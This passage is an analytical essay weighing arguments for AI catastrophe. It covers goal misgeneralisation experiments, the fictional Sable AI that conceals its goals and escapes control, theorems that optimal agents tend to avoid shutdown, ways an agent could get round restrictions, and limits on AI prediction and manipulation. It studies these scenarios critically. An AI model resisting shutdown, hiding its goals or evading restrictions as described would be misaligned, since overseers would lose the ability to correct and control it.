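Defenders of the analogy can answer that the mismatch has a different cause, which also applies to gradient descent. Selection acts on what an animal does, whatever its motive, and the training score likewise depends only on what the model puts out. Suppose one set of parameters produces good answers because the model has the goal its developers intended, and another produces the same answers because the model has a different goal that happens to favor them in training. Both get the same score, however finely the procedure adjusts the parameters.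 Yudkowsky has long argued from evolution that training hard on an exact objective need not produce a mind that pursues it.

Some small experiments support the defenders. Thorstad (2026) describes two of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. In the other, an agent trained to harvest trees where there were many learned to chop as fast as possible, and it cut down every tree in its new surroundings. Neither agent had a genome, so a mismatch between the intended goal and the learned one doesn't require a coarse channel.

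Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible reasons. This shows that the model can tell which plans people would find monstrous, but it is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do, since developers train models to give that sort of answer. Still, Thorstad is right that no known example comes close to the degree of mismatch a catastrophe would require.

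Evolution therefore shows that a process which selects for results can produce a mind with other aims. It doesn't show that this nearly always happens, or that the aims will be completely unrelated to what was selected for. Most parents love their children, for example, which is close to what selection favoured. Collier also gives a reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's own view depends much on the analogy. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he already expected its values to go wrong by shifting abruptly as it improved itself. If he reached the same conclusion without assuming a blind training process, the comparison with evolution may illustrate his view more than it supports it.

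Other analogies in the dispute are weaker. To argue that slow progress would not help, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who try to enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, they will one day act together and kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow childhood would make them safer. Because the case is invented, it contains only what Yudkowsky and Soares put into it. Barnett and colleagues instead compare AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world either, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range. Unlike the dragons, Microsoft is real, and it shows that such a range exists. But it is made up of people who would refuse to help exterminate humanity, and the dispute is about whether AIs would refuse.

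### Sable and the conjunction fallacy

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about an imaginary woman, Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. They asked people which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. They must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims A and B,

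P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

and judging otherwise is the *conjunction fallacy*.

People may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem because no one saw both options. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters seem to have judged the combination more likely because it was a better explanation.

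One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about a fictional AI, Sable, that defeats humanity. For the story to come true, Sable has to acquire goals its developers never intended, conceal them, escape control, gather resources and win. According to Collier, the plot also includes tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond. Such details help readers picture the events, but each one can only make the whole story less probable, and the story can't be more likely than its least likely step.

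This is not an objection to the book's thesis, which is much broader than the story. An AI could defeat humanity without molecular machines, so the chance that some AI defeats humanity by any route is at least as high as the chance of Sable's route, and could be far higher. Proving that the machines are impossible would rule out only one route. For the same reason, a reader should not become more confident that AI will defeat humanity just because the story is gripping. It should change her mind only if it shows her a route she had ruled out and she now thinks each step of it is possible.

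Optimists also offer scenarios, such as Barnett and colleagues' expectation that companies will keep finding and patching faults, as they think OpenAI has done so far. Extending this to superintelligence assumes that faults will be noticed in time, that the patches will hold, and that no early fault will be too large to survive. This scenario sounds more sober than the Sable one because it resembles what has already happened, but the conjunction rule applies equally to both.

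The best defence of a concrete story is that the writer has to decide details that an abstract claim leaves open. Someone can say "AI would take over" without deciding whether there is one AI or several, how quickly it improves, or why nobody stops it. A writer who tells the story has to settle all of this, so readers can see what it assumes, though that only helps if somebody then argues for the assumptions. Collier's review, for example, finds little argument for the sudden leap in ability that plays a major part in Sable's victory. She could also compare the story with *AI 2027*, a dated scenario in which several competing AIs become more capable over a period of years and people have many chances to catch them misbehaving. That difference matters for policy, and an abstract statement of the danger could easily have hidden it.

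### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Mathematical proof seems to offer firmer support. MIRI supports premise 4 by arguing that resources and control help with almost any goal. This is a case of what Bostrom and others call *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as survival and power. Critics suspected that people were merely projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute with a proof.

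Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing moves that collects the most reward possible. In a simplified version of their example, the agent has three possible first moves, none of which can be undone. It can shut down and stay off forever, go left into a room with one place to stay, or go right into a room with two. It could therefore end up in any of four places, and we can suppose that only the final one affects its reward.

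Now give the four places the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in every possible order. There are 24 orders.

| First move | Places to end up | Orders in which it is the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 6 |
| Left | 1 | 6 |
| Right | 2 | 12 |

Being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves the agent three others. These four outcomes can be ranked in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the agent does best to avoid shutdown, although nobody gave it a desire to survive. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in the original example, for every reward function, avoiding shutdown is best in at least three quarters of the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states.

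Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Formally, the power of a state *s* is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, V* is the most reward it can collect starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which it already has. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in the right-hand room has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

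The general theorem compares two moves that lead into separate parts of the world. If one part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among states favour the larger part as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies immediately can reach only one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring.

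This is a real result, and it answers the charge that only a confused person could expect a machine to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues are careful to say that it covers agents that act optimally and can observe the whole state of their world, while real agents do neither. Seeking power can also be a detour from an agent's goal, and in another small example the move that led to more power was optimal only a third of the time. The researchers conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. They also don't claim to have proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

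### From the theorems to catastrophe

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges, and Thorstad's 2026 paper develops the case against Turner and colleagues in detail. He begins by arguing that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it, a point that also applies to informal arguments. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The usefulness of power gives even less reason to conclude that an agent will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is the claim the argument for catastrophe needs.

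A pessimist could fairly reply that Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he has scruples, and an AI might have none. But this reply concedes that instrumental convergence can't support the case for catastrophe by itself. The case also needs a strong form of premise 2 (that the AI's goals are wrong), in which the AI cares so little about people that it would sacrifice them.

Thorstad first objects that the theorems support a different claim from the one in dispute. They give a reason to expect that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but they don't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity. An agent with more power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, is better placed to achieve its goals, which could be to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might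 close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

The second objection replaces the single off state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. With a hundred such states in the example above, 100 of the 103 possible endings are in Dreamland, so by the same counting about 97% of orders favour going there. If we trust this count, the danger is easy to fix. But if we think a clever agent would regard a hundred ways of counting sheep as much the same, we no longer trust the count, and we shouldn't trust the earlier count of one off state against three others either.

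This seems right about the counting, but it doesn't address a simpler argument that an AI would resist shutdown, which is that an AI with a job to do in the outside world can't do it while switched off or idle. That argument depends on a fact about the AI's goal, though, and the theorems were interesting because they seemed not to need one.

Thorstad's third objection is that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's values doesn't show which values it is likely to have. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who robs old ladies, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to being that man. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, most shuffles favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. To learn what an AI will probably value, we need to know how likely its training is to produce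 each set of values, and the theorems don't model training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

In a later paper, Turner and Tadepalli answer the complaint that no real agent is optimal. They extend the results to many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning, provided these are *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choices. The extended results cover far more of the systems that people might build. They don't meet the third objection, because Turner and Tadepalli still count the possible settings without estimating how likely each one is.

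Turner has since criticised the first paper himself. He now thinks it misleading to approach the subject through optimal policies, and he objects that the paper treats reward as what an AI wants. In training, reward is a signal that adjusts the model's parameters, which doesn't settle what the model ends up pursuing. So even a correct count of reward functions wouldn't be a count of the goals that a trained AI might have. A colleague warned Turner early on that reasoning about optimal policies was misguided. Turner disagreed, which he later called a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are interesting results about agents that plan toward goals of their own.

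*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the idea of power as a convergent goal, but that the idea may be of limited use for prediction unless we know what the agent ultimately wants. The theorems seem to support that conclusion. They should make resistance to shutdown seem more likely to anyone who thought it would require a built-in survival instinct, but should barely affect anyone who already saw that an agent has to stay switched on to do most tasks.

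### Kovarik and colleagues' conditions for a useful model

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would need to contain to test an argument about extinction from AI, and explain their method with a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss, because it is aimed at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A fully realistic model might require calculus, which perhaps nobody in their world has invented. But to test Bob's argument they only need a model in which the rocket and the Moon have directions, the Moon moves, and the journey takes time. A drawing with a stationary Moon can't test his argument, however accurate it is otherwise. Even a drawing that includes all these things can fall short, for instance by leaving out the Moon's diameter.

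Kovarik and colleagues apply this method to the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. They assume an agent that can optimise without limit, and is therefore far stronger than a superintelligence in the usual sense. They examine the argument that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take the world apart for resources, that humans would not survive this, and that a powerful enough agent would get round any restriction. Each step sets a requirement for the model, and they add two general requirements.

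| What the model needs | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Humans, happiness and harm are built from smaller parts | A game with two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue with fixed furniture |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space without people |
| The agent has some way round restrictions: using other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or exploiting something its designers didn't know | A model of Earth inside the game Minecraft |
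| Its makers tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy | Chess, as a model of medieval war |
| Experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | The real world |

A model that fails only the last requirement can still be useful for experiments, but it can't support a rigorous proof.

The example with four endings meets the last requirement, because its best move is easy to work out, but it fails the first three. "Shut down" is only a label, the agent can't dismantle anything, and there are no humans to go extinct. Each of the other requirements seems to make a model more complicated, and a model that met them all might be too complicated to solve. Experiments are not an easy alternative, because a direct test would require building an AI that might kill everyone. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible" to existing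 scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

If they are right, the lack of a rigorous proof of the danger is hardly evidence of safety, since we would expect to lack one whether or not the danger is real. A simple model in which everything turns out well shouldn't reassure anybody either. But the fact that simple models can't show the danger doesn't support the claim that AI will kill everyone, which still needs evidence of its own. In the rocket example, the lack of calculus gives Bob no reason to be 95% sure of a miss.

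Evidence may still be possible. It is plausible that a complete model would be unsolvable, but Kovarik and colleagues have not proved it, and scientists study many systems they can't solve exactly, such as the weather. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into smaller problems with manageable models. Researchers can study whether a trained agent keeps its intended goal in a new setting, as with the keys and chests, without modelling extinction. The claim Kovarik and colleagues examine is about extreme optimisation, so it leaves open how much optimisation it would take to cause extinction and whether any real machine could reach that level.

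## How much a superintelligence could know and predict

Kovarik and colleagues' imaginary agent can optimise without limit, and the agent in Turner and colleagues' theorems can see the whole state of its world. No machine will have such powers, but arguments for premise 3, that AI systems will get their way against human opposition, sometimes come close to assuming them. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) criticises one such story. In the story, a sentence from an AI locked in a box slightly changes the tone of voice you use with the next person you meet, which sets off a chain of events that ends with tiny machines killing everyone. To plan that, the AI would have to foresee every event in the chain.

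In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. Heninger and Johnson quote his conclusion that "for it, nothing would be uncertain". A real machine would have incomplete data and limited computing power, and some systems would magnify tiny errors so quickly that even nearly perfect data would not help for long. Greater intelligence makes up for some of these limits much better than for others.

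### What a falling apple could teach

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, imagines a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, transmitting some 4.2 million bits over about a month and a half, and similar messages follow every ten years. From a handful of them, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used the observations available to him very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

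The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, thinks this is wrong or at least misleading. He grants that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. It might work out from the shifting markings on the apple that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object, and three frames are enough to suggest acceleration. But the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records nothing useful.

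His main objection is that many different laws fit the same frames. The apple could be falling because masses attract each other, because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation looks like the least plausible of these, because it needs an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. A video of two apples would even seem to count against Newton, since they fall side by side and not toward each other. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such a weak force, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out draughts. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are harder still to detect. Astronomers found one of them by photographing starlight near the Sun during an eclipse. (titotal's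 own pictures of an apple and some grass turn out to be computer graphics, and the software that made them included neither theory.)

titotal is arguing against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. He reads the passage as giving Newton's law a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent one after a single frame. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be on the list. That is more believable, especially for a mind so fluent in geometry that Einstein's equations look simple to it. But being on the list isn't worth much. If several laws predict the same three frames to within the camera's precision, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

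Yudkowsky acknowledges that, in theory, one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. This limit is generous, since twenty bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million. He also grants that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and titotal's examples are mostly cases where the data isn't correlated with the thing to be inferred.

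A superintelligence could probably come up with hypotheses very quickly and see which experiment would decide between them, but somebody would still have to do the experiment. This hardly matters for known physics, because an AI can read a textbook, but it does matter when nobody has recorded the answer. If a guard sets a lock to a random six-digit code, for example, no mind could use her diaries to improve on a one-in-a-million guess. A superintelligence might get the code by watching her hand or bribing her, but that requires acting in the physical world, which may be slow.

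### Problems too large to compute

Even with complete data, some questions take too long to answer. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of cities. For 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some exact methods avoid checking most of the routes, but the worst-case time for every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of cities. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast exact method exists, though nobody has proved it, and if they are right, a superintelligence won't find one either.

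Real problems are often much easier than the worst case, which is the hardest set of cities anybody could draw up. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. A salesman also rarely needs the shortest route. If a detour is never shorter than the direct road, a method from the 1970s quickly finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and other methods usually do much better. Even simplified versions of protein folding are intractable in the worst case, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many real proteins well. Evolution favoured proteins that fold reliably, so the ones in our bodies are not the worst case.

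Sometimes, however, even a good approximation takes a lot of computation. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons. To store their full quantum state on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, a computer would need 10⁸⁴ numbers. Physicists use approximations that need far less computation, but the simplest can be wrong by a factor of two about the band gap, a basic property that helps determine the colour of an LED. More accurate methods soon become too slow for large systems. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations than ours, but how much better is an unanswered mathematical question, so neither side should assume an answer.

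*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, uses chess to argue that shortcuts are often missing even where people know all the rules. DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on evaluations from the chess program Stockfish, so that it could judge positions without looking ahead. The network played fast games at grandmaster level but remained weaker than Stockfish, which does look ahead. The essay concedes that the theorems about hard problems concern the worst case, and that "the world might consist entirely of the tractable cases". It considers this unlikely because people have so often looked for shortcuts and failed to find them. That is reasonable, though human failures are weaker evidence about a mind that is better at finding shortcuts. The network also plays well enough to beat nearly every human, and an AI may not need to do better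 than that.

### Why small errors ruin long forecasts

Heninger and Johnson's main argument against Laplace is about *chaotic systems*, in which small errors about the present grow exponentially. Someone with exactly correct data could predict such a system exactly, but predictions from approximately correct data stay approximately correct only for a while.

The standard formula shows how long. Let ε be the error in the first measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t* the error is about ε × e^(λt). If Δ is the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast is useful until

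T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Suppose temperature errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and considers the forecast useless once it is off by 10 degrees. Then Δ/ε is 100, and T is about 13 days. With instruments a thousand times better, T is about 33 days. The improvement adds twenty days, and adding another twenty would require another thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns".

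She can't reduce ε to zero, because instruments have finite precision, theories are reliable only where people have tested them, and heat and quantum effects add noise. No system is fully isolated either. According to *The Structure of Opacity*, the physicist Michael Berry argued that the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions.

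*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works out a simpler case. Three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius, stand 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless table. Because the bumpers are curved, two balls on almost the same path strike at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the next bumper, the gap between them has grown at least fivefold, and after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ times the original gap. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing a ball more precisely than about the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces, that error has grown to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a bumper, and no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond that point. By the same calculation, someone who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and aiming a million times more precisely would add only eight or nine more.

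Some facts about a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than we can. In more complicated systems, though, the statistics can also drift chaotically, which makes long-range forecasts of averages fail.

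### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than guesses based on a place's past weather. Meteorologists have long put the theoretical limit of forecasting at about two weeks, a figure that goes back to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model.

The limit may be stricter than the formula suggests. Palmer (2024) writes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that prediction beyond a fixed time seems impossible, however small the initial error. The usual explanation is that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, all the improvements together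 would never add more than ten days.

Recent work with machine learning, however, seems to suggest that weather can be predicted weeks ahead. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a model trained on past weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and used gradient descent to adjust the starting conditions so that the forecast would have been better. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and on average the error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts, for which they tuned the starting conditions over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

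Vonich and Hakim had to know the weather in advance to find the right starting conditions, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. They say nobody yet knows whether anyone could find such conditions in real time. When they put the tuned conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%. A more accurate picture of the atmosphere should have helped both models by similar amounts, so much of the tuning was probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) supports this explanation. When Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, the forecasts improved by a similar amount.

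AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in conventional simulations, tiny disturbances grow quickly in storm clouds and affect the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* reports that AI models fail to capture this effect. Vonich and Hakim checked their forecasts against the real weather, so this objection doesn't refute their result. But their version of GraphCast can't represent individual storms, and they claim only to have tested large-scale weather.

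The two-week limit therefore looks less certain than it did, though no one has beaten it by this method without hindsight. The work also shows how much the forecast range depends on λ. In the tuned forecasts, errors doubled about every 5.8 days. Vonich and Hakim warn against treating this as the atmosphere's own rate, but if it were, a thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by 58 days rather than 20. Calculating a limit from chaos requires knowing how fast errors grow in the system, and nobody knows that for wars or elections.

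Claims about simpler systems need the same care. Gilpin (2023) tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems, and the best gave accurate predictions for up to two dozen *Lyapunov times*, each the time in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold. In 24 Lyapunov times an error grows about 26 billion-fold, so such forecasts need almost perfect data, which are available in a computer simulation but not from a weather station. *How chaotic is chaos?* calls claims of accuracy beyond even one Lyapunov time dubious. That seems too strict for simulations, since an error of one part in a million takes about 14 Lyapunov times to become as large as the quantity being predicted. But it is a sensible warning against applying Gilpin's figure to the real world.

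### Predicting a person

If brains are chaotic, that may limit how well an AI could manipulate people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence and finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at nearly every scale, from single neurons to traffic jams. In one experiment on guinea pigs, connected neurons behaved chaotically, with errors doubling every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Recordings from human brains during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Scientists disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic or just noisy.

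AI Impacts concludes that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in whatever parts are chaotic. If so, an AI could not rehearse a conversation on a copy of you until it found the words that worked. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about how people tend to behave, as human persuaders do. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that this puts a fairly low limit on how well an AI could manipulate people, but admits that it has not made an obvious check, looking at the most effective brainwashing humans have managed.

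The argument works against the tone-of-voice story, which depends on exactly how one person reacts and then on how a long line of strangers react to each other. It is much weaker against claims about ordinary manipulation. A swindler who sends a million emails doesn't need to know who will answer, only that a few people will. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that many people are already good at manipulating others, with no special access to their neurons. An AI that could raise its success rate from 1% to 3% would be far more dangerous than a human swindler, even though it still couldn't predict what any particular victim would do.

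### Acting without foresight

Most critics of the argument from chaos accept the mathematics but object that an agent can often control what it can't predict. Heninger notes that expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a safe ramp, avoiding the bumpers where its path is chaotic. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. A LessWrong reviewer of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* took it as evidence that chaos doesn't limit skill, and quoted the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. If Gwern is right, we can learn almost nothing from the 12-bounce limit about how high a score is possible.

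The reason is feedback. If errors double every two days and an agent corrects its course every day, an error grows by only about 40% before the next correction. The agent can continue this way for years without needing to predict more than a day ahead. Another commenter on the pinball essay gives the example of fusion reactors, which contain gas so hot and unstable that it would escape within milliseconds if left alone. Fast control systems that aren't very intelligent keep it in place.

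To control a chaotic system through feedback, AI Impacts explains, the controller has to act before the errors grow large, and its actions have to affect whatever the chaos amplifies. Complete control of a chaotic brain would require precise adjustments inside the skull more than once a second. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay added that a system drifts away as soon as the controller loses contact with it, and that people with quick feedback of their own can undo what a distant planner has done. So an AI in constant contact with the world could manage without much foresight, but an AI confined to a box and allowed to send out only one sentence would need a lot of it.

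A clever agent can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on anything unpredictable. The commenter who mentioned fusion reactors suggests that somebody who really needed a high score at pinball could pay a professional to play, or open the machine and reprogram it. Chaos theory doesn't rule out either plan. As with Sable's molecular machines, showing that one route to power is closed doesn't show that the others are.

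Finally, an AI that wanted to defeat humanity would not have to predict perfectly. As another commenter on the pinball essay put it, "the AI doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". That is true, but chaos may limit the AI's advantage. With the invented figures for temperature errors, a rival with data a thousand times better could forecast the weather 33 days ahead, while everyone else could forecast 13. The extra 20 days would be worth a fortune to a wheat trader, but they would hardly help with a plan that depended on the weather a year from now.

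The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a version of this argument, which AI Impacts discusses. They think high intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones, and they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, people helped by narrow AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligence in long-term strategy. AI Impacts doubts this, because the data could just mean that chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma, and because people do badly at many tasks that aren't inherently unpredictable.

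### A sceptical prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. This prediction can be tested long before anyone builds a superintelligence. It makes sense if trained people already do these tasks nearly as well as possible.

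Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained forecasters on geopolitical questions. The natural test is a tournament in which people and AI systems answer the same questions, such as the Metaculus Cup. A single AI win would not refute the prediction, because many entrants in an open tournament are amateurs, the winner of a large field has usually been lucky as well as good, and some questions may have nothing to do with geopolitics. The AI might also have copied the average human forecast, if it could see it. A clear lead over trained forecasters on geopolitical questions, in several tournaments and without access to their forecasts, would refute the prediction. It would be supported if the best AIs and the best human teams levelled off at about the same score. That could happen because the questions were inherently unpredictable or because both groups lacked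 the same data, and better information could raise scores only in the second case.

The evidence about persuasion is more direct. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had been more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. That is a meaningful advantage over trained humans, but the donors probably did not act against their own interest. Most people who give to a good cause are glad they did, and changing your mind in a debate needn't harm you. A closer test of whether AI can persuade people to act against their interest would compare it with skilled swindlers at talking people into bad investments, though researchers could hardly run that test with real savings.

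Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion could therefore still be true as worded, but there is now less reason to believe it, because professional persuaders turned out to be well short of the limit of persuasion when they asked people for money. Someone could still argue that people resist much more strongly when a request would harm them, but they would now need separate evidence for that.

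## How far intelligence turns into power

The limits on prediction don't settle how powerful a superintelligence would be, because foreseeing events is a different ability from changing them. A prisoner may know exactly when the guards change shifts and still have no way to open the door. Heninger and Johnson think people often tacitly assume that a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". Critics answer that intelligence isn't magic. Hardly anyone disputes that, so it is more useful to ask how much power a superintelligence would need for a particular argument to hold.

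### Near-omnipotence and the weaker claim

*Near-omnipotence* is the assumption that a superintelligence can achieve whatever physics allows. It implies the weaker claim that a superintelligence would defeat people who tried to stop it, because no law of physics rules that out. The weaker claim can be true without near-omnipotence, just as a hunter with a rifle can kill a bear without being able to cure his own cold.

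The premises of the standard argument need different amounts of this power.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone will build AI more capable than any human (premise 1) | Neither claim |
| Its goals will differ from those its developers intended (premise 2) | Neither claim |
| It will get its way, starting with many copies, money and internet access (premise 3) | The weaker claim |
| It will get its way, starting from a sealed computer that can send out one sentence (premise 3) | Something close to near-omnipotence |
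| The result will be human extinction (premise 4 at its strongest) | The weaker claim, plus the means to keep its own machines running without people |
| No safeguard of any kind could hold | Near-omnipotence |

Most of the case for catastrophe would therefore hold even if someone proved that superintelligence could not be nearly omnipotent. But that proof would rule out the claim in the last row, which is the one that makes work on safeguards look pointless.

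### The god scenario

In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes how his thinking came to center on the idea of an all-powerful machine. In the *god scenario*, an intelligence explosion suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity, which leads to salvation, extinction or something worse. If asked, he would have put its probability well below 50%. But other futures, such as a slow climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, felt much less real to him, and he kept returning to the god scenario. He attributes this partly to a liking for science fiction, a very engaging blog post, and a high regard for intelligence that he admits is probably more emotional than logical.

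None of this is a reason to think the god scenario is false, and Wulfsohn still considers it a real possibility that people should prepare for. But someone who can imagine only an all-powerful machine will see no use in safeguards that might restrain a less powerful one. Research on other scenarios eventually made them more vivid to him. By 2018 he was most worried about a future in which people keep control of AI, several world powers acquire it at about the same time, and today's political problems remain. One commenter thought that most people working on extinction risk from AI didn't believe in an extreme version of the god scenario, but added that most credible alternatives also seem very dangerous.

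The scenario can mislead sceptics too. Someone who finds a machine god ridiculous may throw out the weaker claim along with it.

### Why more intelligence may achieve little

The *returns to intelligence* are how much more an agent achieves at a task for each increase in its intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five things that can keep these returns low. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Human institutions slow things down with laws, permits and reluctance. Finally, no agent can break the laws of physics, however intelligent it is.

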